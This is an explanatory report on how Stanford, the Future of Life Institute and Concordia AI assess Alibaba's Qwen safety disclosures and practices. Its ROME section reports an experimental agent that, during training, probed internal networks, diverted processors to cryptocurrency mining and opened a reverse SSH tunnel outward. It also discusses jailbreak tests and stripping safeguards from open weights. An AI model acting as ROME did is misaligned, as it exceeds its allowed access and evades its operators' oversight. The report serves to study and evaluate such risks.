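# Outside assessments of Alibaba's AI safety practices and transparency

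## What Alibaba publishes about the safety of Qwen

Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba Group, has released the Qwen family of AI models since 2023. The models hold conversations, write code and work with images, audio and video. Qwen is one of the most widely distributed model families. According to the World Internet Conference (2025), a Chinese industry body whose entry on Qwen reads as promotional, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 derivative models by November 2025.

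Outsiders have tried in several ways to find out how Alibaba manages the risks of its widely used models. Researchers at Stanford University score AI companies on how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has a panel of experts grade them on safety. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, focuses on Chinese developers, and independent testers examine the models directly by trying to make them do harm. Everyone except the testers relies heavily on the little that Alibaba has published.

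### Open models and closed ones

Most Qwen models are open-weight, meaning Alibaba publishes the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them, including by training out the safeguards. Alibaba cannot recall a downloaded model or see what people do with it.

The largest models carry the name "Max", and Alibaba has been inconsistent about releasing their weights. In 2025 it kept Qwen3-Max closed, offering it only through its own services. It did the same with Qwen3.7-Max and did not disclose that model's size, architecture or training data, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. It then released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the same company, describes the download as a text-only version, without the hosted model's image input, under a custom licence that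 puts conditions on large commercial users. The model had neither a technical report nor a model card when the article appeared.

Alibaba launched its current flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 16, 2026, and again withheld the weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 71 billion active at any one time, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*. Alibaba says smaller open-weight versions should follow soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

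### Safety frameworks and system cards

Developers now usually show their safety work in two kinds of document. The first, a frontier safety framework, is a standing policy. In it, the developer names the dangerous capabilities it worries about, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them. It also sets a threshold for each capability and commits to tighter security around the weights, stronger safeguards, or a delayed release if a model crosses it. Anthropic published the first well-known example in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

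A system card, which some developers call a model card, covers a single release. It reports the developer's safety tests of that model and their results, often along with results from outside testers. If a developer promises a test in its framework but reports no result for it in the card, any reader can see the gap and ask about it.

As of early December 2026, Alibaba does not appear to have published a frontier safety framework. The Future of Life Institute grades every company in its index on this document. Qwen's download pages include documents labeled model cards, but these mostly explain how to run the models and how well they perform.

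### What there is instead

The longest documents are the technical reports. The Qwen3 report, from May 2025, covers the engineering in detail, including the 36 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word), the 119 languages and dialects, and each stage of training. It also has many pages of capability benchmarks. Safety appears in it as one of several labels, along with "educational value", that Alibaba's annotation system attached to the training data.

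Alibaba's earlier reporting was a little better on this point. When the Qwen team launched Qwen2 in June 2024, its announcement included results from a limited safety test. A small table compared how often Qwen2, GPT-4 and a model from the French company Mistral gave harmful answers to requests involving illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy violations.

Alibaba's *Model Governance* page lists six principles for AI development, including "Safety and Reliability" and "Trustworthiness and Controllability", and forbids using Qwen for child abuse material, terrorism, fraud, human trafficking and unauthorised surveillance. Alibaba also tells users to have a qualified professional review medical, legal and financial output. It enforces its rules through automated checks, human review and user reports, and can suspend repeat offenders. The list of prohibited uses omits biological, chemical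 and nuclear weapons. A larger problem is that suspending an account does not stop someone from running a downloaded copy, and the Apache 2.0 licence on most open Qwen models places no restrictions on use.

Alibaba Cloud says somewhat more about training in a newer document, *Qwen/Wan*, a data disclosure statement last updated on January 4, 2026. It lists the general sources of its data as public internet text, non-public data from partners, paid contractors, and synthetic data from its own models. The company says that before the main training run it labels data for safety and filters out what it considers high-risk. Afterwards, it trains the model on question-and-answer pairs about "violations, biases, ethics, and harmful behaviors". The statement gives no figures for how much data the filters removed or how the model behaved before and after these steps. The timing suggests a link to a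 California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers to post summaries of their training data.

Alibaba's most tangible contribution is Qwen3Guard, an open-weight classifier released in September 2025 that other developers can place around a model to catch unsafe requests and answers. *Inside Qwen’s Midnight Release*, a trade write-up by Instant Consumer Technology Team, lists a training set of 1.19 million annotated examples and model sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One variant checks each token as the main model generates it, so it can interrupt a bad answer partway. The tool is useful and free, but it works only where someone chooses to install it, and a person who wants harmful output from a downloaded Qwen model will leave it off.

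Alibaba gave safety unusual prominence when it launched Qwen4-Max. It said it had kept training data for defensive security work, such as finding and repairing software flaws, removed data that would improve attack skills, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Stan reports. Jornal Económico's *Alibaba lança novo modelo de inteligência artificial com reforço da cibersegurança* (2026) attributes the statement on cyber data to Alibaba's official site. These statements address the right subjects and are more specific than anything on the governance page, but they only describe what Alibaba did in training. To judge whether it worked, a reader would want to compare Qwen4-Max's scores on hacking and weapons tests with those of Qwen3.8-Max. The cyber claim is particularly hard to take on trust because finding a flaw to fix it requires much the same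 skill as finding one to exploit it.

### Stanford's transparency index

The most systematic record of what Alibaba does not publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) leads. The December 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each a question about disclosure that is scored one point or none. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* lists each question for Qwen3 with the evidence found, the score and the reason for it.

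Under the strict scoring standard, Alibaba received no credit for listing all 119 languages in Qwen3's training data, because the indicator also requires each major language's share. It also received no credit for several paragraphs on data processing, because they described the methods only vaguely.

Alibaba scored 26 points, placing tenth of thirteen companies. IBM led with 95, and the average was about 41. Meta scored 31, and Mistral, xAI and Midjourney all scored lower than Alibaba, so this level of secrecy is not unique to Chinese companies.

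Alibaba earns most of its points for what it discloses about engineering and distribution: model architecture, training stages, capability tests, version history and terms of use. It discloses almost nothing about risk.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks taxonomy | A list of the risks the developer considered | 0 | Only "scattered references to general safety considerations" |
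| Risks evaluation | Measured results for most of those risks, published at release | 0 | No specific, quantified evaluations |
| Mitigations efficacy | Risk results before and after safety training | 0 | No information on mitigations |
| Risk thresholds | What the developer scores, how, and which result would block, delay or change a release | 0 | No explicit thresholds |
| Government commitments | A list of commitments to government bodies | 1 | Alibaba takes part in a Chinese safety pledge |

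Indicators 47 to 58 cover risks, outside evaluation, mitigations, theft of the weights, staged release and thresholds. Alibaba scored zero on all twelve, even though a developer can earn the point on eight of them by stating that it does nothing of the kind. For example, a company that has hired no outside evaluators gets credit for saying so. A zero therefore shows that Alibaba said nothing on the subject, but not whether it did the work.

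The index's main limitation as evidence about safety is that it counts disclosures, so a careless company that discloses a lot could outscore a careful one that discloses little. Some of Alibaba's 26 points are also generous. Stanford CRFM gave it one for protecting outside developers against adversarial attacks, based on a content moderation service and defences against traffic floods, which have little to do with someone tricking a language model. It gave another for explaining how Alibaba enforces its usage policy, based on a single sentence saying that Alibaba "may use automated detection and monitoring mechanisms".

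The scores also describe an older model, Qwen3. Alibaba's January 2026 data statement might now earn it a point or two on data sources. But Qwen4-Max would lose the point for open weights and probably the one for detailed architecture, which Alibaba earned by posting a configuration file with the download. Alibaba had already disclosed less with Qwen3 by leaving out the overlap between training data and test questions, which it had published for Qwen2.

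### The pledges Alibaba signed, and those it did not

The one point in the table for government commitments comes from a set of safety commitments that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the government, published in December 2024. Alibaba was one of the seventeen initial signatories. Stanford CRFM lists the pledge as the China AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework.

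Signatories promise to set up a team responsible for safety, to manage risk throughout a model's life and to red-team their models before release, meaning that testers deliberately try to make them fail or cause harm. They also promise to protect data and infrastructure, to be more open about their safety practices, and to support safety research. These commitments overlap a good deal with those of Western companies. But the pledge sets no capability thresholds and does not require signatories to publish a framework or test results. A year after Alibaba signed, Stanford's scorers could find no red-teaming results for Qwen3, despite the promise of more openness.

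Alibaba has not signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies agreed to at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments require each company to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risk and a promise to halt development or deployment if it cannot keep the risk below them. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, signed at the outset, so the commitments were open to Chinese companies.

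Alibaba was also not among the signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission listed in August 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a written risk framework and a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying law, the AI Act, applies to any company that places such a model on the European market, whether or not it has signed.

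### Does Chinese law fill the gap?

Alibaba advertises Qwen as having a "strong emphasis on safety, transparency, and control", but it publishes too little for outsiders to check the safety claim. In Alibaba's defence, it works under some of the most demanding AI rules anywhere, and the state has already looked at information that the public cannot see.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical document of February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, set out what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination,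 breaches of commercial secrecy and infringement of other people's rights. Testers sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should decline, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

According to *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI*, an item on the investor news service Longport, the company screens training data, adds safety material during training, and runs a "comprehensive security assessment" before launch to ensure the "qualification rate" of the model's output on each risk. After launch it relies on external filters and daily inspections. Alibaba's *Business integrity* says Qwen was among the first models to win enhanced-level certification under the national standard for generative AI safety. So Alibaba very probably does test its models before release, and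 Stanford's zero scores do not mean that nobody at the company works on safety.

Hardly any of it reaches the public, though. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, with each service's name, company and date, but not the assessments or scores. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file data. These labels show where the content came from but don't describe how the model behaves under attack.

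China's regulators based the rules on earlier controls over online information, and the tests cover what a chatbot says to the public. Finding out whether a model could help a skilled person culture a pathogen, or could run a cyberattack by itself, takes separate tests. The 2024 document mentions AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It tells providers to pay attention to these dangers but sets no test or pass mark for them. A government-backed governance framework of September 2025 covers loss of control and weapons misuse at more length, but as guidance. None of these texts requires Alibaba to measure a catastrophic risk or to withhold a model that poses one. The Interim Measures also do not apply to Qwen's weights abroad, where companies can run downloaded copies that no Chinese assessor has examined in that form.

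Alibaba could more convincingly argue that open weights are a kind of disclosure. Anyone with the hardware can run an open Qwen model, attack it and publish the results without asking permission, and many researchers have. But they can do this only after release, when it is too late to hold the model back, and they still learn little about what Alibaba tested or decided beforehand. Qwen4-Max's weights are not open, so researchers can test it only through Alibaba's servers.

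## The Future of Life Institute's grades for Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades based on reviewers' judgment of whether they are doing enough about risk, whereas Stanford's scorers count what companies disclose. In July 2026, the index gave Alibaba Cloud a D-, which put it sixth of nine companies. No company got higher than a C+.

### How the grading works

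The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment: the safety tests a company has run on its current flagship model.
- Current Harms: benchmark scores, privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks: the company's written policy for severe risks.
- Existential Safety: plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability: company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
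- Information Sharing: openness with the public and governments, including on policy.

The institute's staff gather evidence on each indicator from model cards, research papers, policies, press reports and benchmark results, and put it in grading sheets organized by company. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on April 20, 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu AI) returned it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The evidence goes up to June 3, 2026.

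Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, using a written scale to give each company one letter per domain. In Risk Assessment, an A means comprehensive tests with independent review and an F means no credible assessment. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can treat a missing weapons test as decisive while another gives more weight to the lack of outside testers.

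The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades with equal weight. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed about Alibaba.

### From last place to sixth

Alibaba also got a D- in the previous edition, in December 2025, when its score of 0.98, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, was the lowest of eight. By July its score had fallen to 0.87, but it had risen two places because xAI and DeepSeek had dropped from a D to an F, with scores of 0.65 and 0.47. Mistral joined the index in last place with 0.33.

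Alibaba's fall is too small to mean much, since a drop from C- to D in a single domain would account for all of it. The panel had also gained a member, Robert Trager of Oxford, and the index had gained two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The gap between Alibaba and fifth-placed Z.ai (0.88) is even smaller, and one reviewer could reverse it by changing one grade by a full letter.

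The domain grades are more informative than the rank. The Future of Life Institute's July scorecard gives these for Alibaba:

| Domain | Alibaba | Value of that letter | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | 0 | C+ |
| Current Harms | C- | 1.7 | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | D- | 0.7 | B- |
| Existential Safety | F | 0 | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | D- | 0.7 | B |
| Information Sharing | D | 1.0 | B+ |

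The six values add up to 4.1, for an average of about 0.68, below the published 0.87. Rounding probably explains the difference. The institute averages the underlying scores and appears to round down when converting them to letters. Anthropic's overall 2.66 became a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 became an F because a D- starts at 0.7. If the domain grades work the same way, a domain average of 1.9 would appear as a C- and one of 0.6 as an F.

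On that assumption, Alibaba's six letter grades fit any overall score from 0.68 to about 1.1. At least one reviewer probably gave Alibaba some credit in a domain it failed, because if both Fs were zeros, its averages in the other four domains would all have to be almost at the top of their grade bands.

### Risk tests and frameworks

Under Risk Assessment, the grading sheet for Qwen3.5-Max, Alibaba's flagship at the time, has "Not Mentioned" for all five kinds of dangerous capability evaluation: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming against human control, and manipulation. The Future of Life Institute also found no public mention of outside testing before release and no bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

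Meta's entry is an example of what Alibaba's could have included. Meta tested its Muse Spark model without safeguards and found it capable enough to count as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. It then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and it published its reasoning, so readers can assess that judgement for themselves. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological test questions.

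A company could avoid an F while disclosing little. xAI got a D- after publishing a few pages of scores on public tests of biology, hacking and deception, with no formal risk rating and no outside testing specified. Some of the gaps in Alibaba's column are common to the whole industry. The sheet shows no independent review of safety tests at any of the nine companies, and none had run a trial on its current flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm.

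Under the written scale for Safety Frameworks, a company with "no credible framework" gets an F. Alibaba has no framework, yet it got a D-. The reviewers gave it a little credit for having dedicated safety staff and for signing the December 2024 Chinese industry pledge, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic". DeepSeek, which also signed the pledge and has no framework, got an F.

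The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba for staff on the basis of what it calls a "two-layered safety strategy", in which one team works on the Qwen models and another on security across Alibaba. Having two teams could be a strength, since the security team does not depend on the model developers to notice a problem. But the framework sheet does not give either team's size or responsibilities, whereas for Z.ai it names a safety centre with more than ten technical staff and describes their work.

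### Whistleblowers, long-term plans and openness

Alibaba has not published a whistleblower policy or details of any related procedures. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies, while Google DeepMind and Meta have shared details of their policies or related procedures. The reviewers also cited a documented case of "retaliation against [a] sexual assault whistleblower" at Alibaba. The case did not involve AI, but an engineer worried about a model would want to know how the company has treated others who spoke up.

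That makes Alibaba's D- for governance a little puzzling. Z.ai and DeepSeek got an F in the same domain, although the reviewers knew of no retaliation at either company, and the Future of Life Institute's summary of their comments does not explain why Alibaba scored higher.

Six of the nine companies, including Alibaba, failed Existential Safety. The reviewers saw little sign that Alibaba had engaged with the possibility of losing control of very capable AI. The top companies got only a D+ or a D in this category, mostly for their research records and their support of outside researchers. The reviewers did not think any of them had a credible plan either.

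Alibaba received a D in Information Sharing, the same grade as Z.ai and xAI. It does not publish its products' system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) or a specification of how its models are meant to behave. Anthropic publishes both. The domain also covers voluntary agreements, including the Seoul commitments and the European code of practice, neither of which Alibaba has signed.

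Z.ai's result suggests that the unreturned survey does not explain Alibaba's grades. Z.ai returned the survey, in which it said it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its model. It still got an F for Risk Assessment and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. The same admission would have earned a point under Stanford's rules if Z.ai had made it publicly.

### The better grade for Current Harms

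Alibaba received a C- in Current Harms, tying with Z.ai for fourth place, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI (F). The reviewers called its benchmark performance "stronger than expected" and credited the company with being open about its models' tendency to misbehave.

The rest of the evidence in this domain is mixed. Users cannot stop Alibaba from training on their content once the company has removed identifying details. The sheet gave all three Chinese companies a single shared "yes" for watermarking because of China's labelling rules, so that answer does not show how well Alibaba's own labels work. It also counted Alibaba's frontier weights as protected, but its evidence did not cover the open-weight Qwen3.8-Max.

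### The ROME incident

The most striking item in Alibaba's file concerns ROME, an experimental agent with 30 billion parameters that can use tools and run code to carry out tasks. Alibaba's researchers were training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards.

During a routine training run, the ROME agent, without being told to, began probing Alibaba's internal networks, diverted some of the graphics processors it was running on to mining cryptocurrency, and opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Because this kind of encrypted connection starts from the inside, a firewall that blocks incoming traffic may let it through, and whoever is at the other end can then use it to connect back in.

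The researchers noticed only after Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations. The suspicious outbound traffic coincided with particular training episodes. The team described the incident in the December 2025 paper that introduced ROME's training system, the Agentic Learning Ecosystem. *Forbes* covered it in March 2026.

The reviewers counted this as an incident but accepted that Alibaba had "properly addressed it". Partial credit seems right, because Alibaba's own security system caught the behaviour, and its researchers traced the cause and published an embarrassing result. The praise for openness about misbehaviour probably also refers to this paper, since the Risk Assessment sheet lists no tests for scheming or misalignment at Alibaba.

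However, general-purpose network security caught the agent, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone was watching for this kind of behaviour. An agent that misused its processors without sending unusual traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer. The incident also happened during training, so even thorough tests of the finished model would have come too late. One indicator in Existential Safety, the domain Alibaba failed, is whether a company monitors its models during internal use.

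### Alleged military ties

The evidence for the indicator on military use is weaker. The Future of Life Institute lists one link as established: Alibaba co-founded the company Qianxun SI with the state-owned arms maker Norinco in 2015, and worked with Norinco in 2019 on uses of China's BeiDou satellite navigation system.

The other items are allegations by the US government. In October 2025 Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress that the Pentagon had concluded Alibaba belonged on its list of companies that aid the Chinese military. In November the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper said it could not independently verify the claims. Alibaba called them "completely false" and said the leak was a "malicious PR operation" meant to undermine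 a trade deal between the United States and China.

The dispute seems to have had little effect on the grade. Anthropic was the only company whose military work the reviewers explicitly weighed.

### What the reviewers want from Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute recommends that Alibaba publish a full safety framework and governance structure, do its own safety research instead of deferring to regulators, and set up and publicise a whistleblower policy. Its language is harshest on the second point, where it says that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI.

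The three recommendations are sensible but not tailored to Alibaba, since Z.ai and DeepSeek received the same ones word for word. The shared text says there is no whistleblowing channel "even absent reported incidents", which contradicts the retaliation case the reviewers cited against Alibaba.

### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on public evidence, which it acknowledges makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies report truthfully about themselves. Like Stanford's zeros, Alibaba's F for Risk Assessment could mean either that the company didn't run the tests or that it ran them and didn't publish the results.

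By a rough calculation, if Alibaba published a framework as good as Meta's, which got a C-, its overall score would rise by about 0.17, enough for a D, without any change to its models. A framework is worth something if the company keeps to it, but the reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development. Those four still hold the top grades for frameworks.

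Letting reviewers choose their own weights allows them to use judgement where a checklist would be crude, and it probably explains why Alibaba did not get an F for a framework it doesn't have. But it also means that outsiders can't reconstruct a grade from the evidence, and a different panel could reasonably have reached a different one. A gap as large as the one between Alibaba's 0.87 and Anthropic's 2.66 would very likely remain with a different panel, but the order of the companies near the bottom might change.

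The institute also campaigns, and two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern its own projects. One is whether a company answered the index survey. The other is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could lose marks on the second indicator for disagreeing with the campaign, though reviewers may give that indicator no weight.

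The report also contains errors. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text. A more serious error is in Alibaba's entry, which lists emergency measures under the ROME incident: the ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, a live emergency drill in the past year, a named incident commander with a round-the-clock duty roster, and 24-hour contacts with government agencies. The entry cites question 32 of the company survey, but the report says elsewhere that Alibaba did not return the survey. The reviewers had this sheet when they graded. If any of them took the measures to be Alibaba's, the company's C- for Current Harms may be too generous.

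## Concordia AI's findings on Alibaba and other Chinese developers

Concordia AI, based in Beijing, tracks Chinese developers. It covers Chinese policies and company reports that foreign assessors can easily miss, and it runs safety tests on Qwen and competing models. Its test results are more favorable to Alibaba than the Future of Life Institute's grades, but the tests cover Qwen as Alibaba released it, and users can alter a downloaded copy.

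### Concordia's ties to developers

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes Concordia as a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise". The description comes from Concordia's own staff and does not mention who funds the organisation.

Concordia is independent but works with AI companies. It wrote that framework, a set of guidelines for releasing powerful open-weight models, jointly with Z.ai. Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai. Concordia developed a broader framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models. Concordia also rates OpenAI's models, and a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (2026).

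These contacts probably help Concordia learn what companies do, but they also give it reasons to stay on good terms with those companies. The framework lists no contributors from Alibaba, so Concordia's praise for Z.ai warrants more caution than its findings on Qwen.

### The State of AI Safety in China reports

Concordia published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023 and has updated it several times since. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on one edition, Ng lists that edition's subjects as government policy, technical research, China's international positions, expert and public opinion, and industry practices. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that the 2026 edition came out on July 14 with an interactive website.

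The clearest trend is the growth in research. *The State of AI Safety in China* (spring 2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. The topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Concordia's count had reached about 36 a month by June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

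That is almost four times as many papers in two years, but the later figures each cover a single month, and conference deadlines can make one month unusually busy. The totals are for the whole country, where research groups are concentrated at universities, so they don't show how much Alibaba contributed.

Concordia AI's newsletter has been more specific about Alibaba. *AI Safety in China #19* reported the December 2024 industry pledge that Alibaba signed. In the first half of 2025, the next issue, *AI Safety in China #20*, covered an Alibaba report on its alignment measures (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend), red-teaming and content screening tools. Stanford's scorers later gave Alibaba no points for mitigations on Qwen3, so they either missed this report or found nothing in it that met their standard for that model. Either way, Alibaba had published more about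 its safety work than the Stanford scores suggest.

Late that year, *AI Safety in China #24* reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank, had tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Most lacked sufficient safeguards against people using them for cyberattacks. The finding covers the models as a group, so it doesn't show whether Alibaba's did better or worse than the other two companies'. The test also shows that an institution close to the Chinese state was examining a risk unrelated to political content.

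Between late May and the end of October 2026, the newsletter's headlines and subheadings mentioned Moonshot limiting the hacking ability of its Kimi model, ByteDance setting up a safety department, DeepSeek working on agents that cheat at their tasks, and Z.ai releasing a model in stages. None mentioned Alibaba, though headlines are weak evidence of what a company does.

### How the risk monitor works

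Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The first report tracked models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia's summary, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, presents the platform as a remedy for two problems: developers' own tests are hard to compare and nobody independently verifies them, and one-off outside tests do not show change over time.

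Concordia gives each model a Capability Score, a Safety Score, and a Risk Index that reflects both. The capability tests measure what a model could contribute to an attack. CyBench, for example, consists of hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions, and BioLP-Bench tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The safety tests measure whether a model withholds dangerous help. SOSBench measures how often it refuses dangerous scientific requests, and StrongReject tests it against 31 jailbreak methods. For loss of control, Concordia uses MASK, a test of honesty, as an early warning sign, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

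A very capable model with strong safeguards can have a lower risk index than a mediocre one that answers everything. Concordia also plots a "Risk Pareto Frontier" of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

In the year before the first report, the highest recorded Risk Index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Safeguards were weak across much of the industry. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of SOSBench's harmful biology requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

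### Qwen's risk rose, then fell

Qwen's Risk Index jumped early that year and then declined in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, showed the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout in all four areas. The least favourable trends were in models from one American and one Chinese company. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan.

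On StrongReject, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80, so at least one Qwen model must have scored 80 or lower. Four in ten of all models scored above 80, and two in ten scored below 60.

The summary gives no scores for individual Qwen models, but a made-up example shows how this type of index can rise and fall while a model family keeps getting more capable. Suppose the index is capability multiplied by the share of safety points a model misses, a simplification that may not match Concordia's formula. A model that scores 50 for capability and 40 out of 100 for safety would then have an index of 50 × 0.6, or 30.

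| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Risk index | Risk index with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Second release | 60 | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Third release | 65 | 60 | 26 | 65 |

The third release looks safest because its better safeguards outweigh its greater capability. If someone removes the safeguards, it becomes the most dangerous of the three. Anyone who downloads an open Qwen model can try to remove them, but users of closed models such as Claude cannot because they never receive the weights.

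Tse and colleagues' framework gives a strong reason to look at the last column. They recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after further training, since a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. They also cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge. Most people lack the money and skill to run and modify the largest models themselves, but one capable team can publish a version with the safeguards removed for everyone else.

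Qwen's decline could also be due to model size rather than better safeguards. Alibaba releases models in many sizes, and a small model released after a large one could lower the family's index by being less capable. Better safeguards are the likelier explanation if the later models were also more capable, but a chart of whole families does not show whether they were.

Qwen's reported decline also did not cover loss of control. Two quarterly reports later, in May 2026, Concordia led with the finding that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Alibaba's ROME incident was a real case of loss of control, so progress on refusing dangerous questions would leave a good part of the company's safety problem unsolved.

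### Version 2.0 and the thresholds

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its headline finding in August was that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". The headline does not name the models, so it is not evidence that Qwen was among them. The increase is much larger than the 17% to 50% in the first report, and some of it may come from changes in the platform's tests or scoring.

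Concordia uses two kinds of threshold in the frameworks it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai. A "red line" is an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions. Developers place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. They can release the weights of a green-zone model freely, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

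Open-weight models should reach these lines at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because developers cannot monitor the use of open-weight models or withdraw access to them. Tse and colleagues give no single number for how much lower. They ask developers to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it can do, and to weigh these against society's ability to withstand the harm. This is sensible, but it leaves a company that wants to release a model plenty of room to decide that the risk is acceptable.

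Even a green-zone release requires baseline safety practices and documentation. Qwen3.8-Max would have struggled to meet that standard, since its weights were available before any technical report or model card. In Alibaba's defence, the framework is voluntary and came out only in November 2026. It also accepts lighter checks for models well below the frontier, which could include many of the smaller Qwen models. But showing that a model qualifies requires measuring its dangerous capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute found no such measurements from Alibaba for Qwen3.5-Max.

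The framework is more favourable to two of Alibaba's practices. It considers it good practice to publish a safety classifier with its weights, benchmarks and a technical report, which fairly describes Qwen3Guard. It also ranks removing hazardous material from training data among the most durable defences available, because later training cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Alibaba says it removed attack-related data when it trained Qwen4-Max. This precaution would be most valuable in the smaller open-weight versions Alibaba has promised, provided it trains them on the same filtered data. It would still not stop users from giving a model dangerous documents while using it.

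### Alibaba beside its Chinese peers

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the clearest contrast. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine the model under controlled conditions. It then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example to follow, though three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai. Still, outsiders can easily check the sequence, and it gave the partners a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still withhold the weights.

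Z.ai's record is mixed, though. The Future of Life Institute noted in December 2025 that Z.ai had begun to share more about its risk assessments, but gave the company a failing grade in that domain in July 2026.

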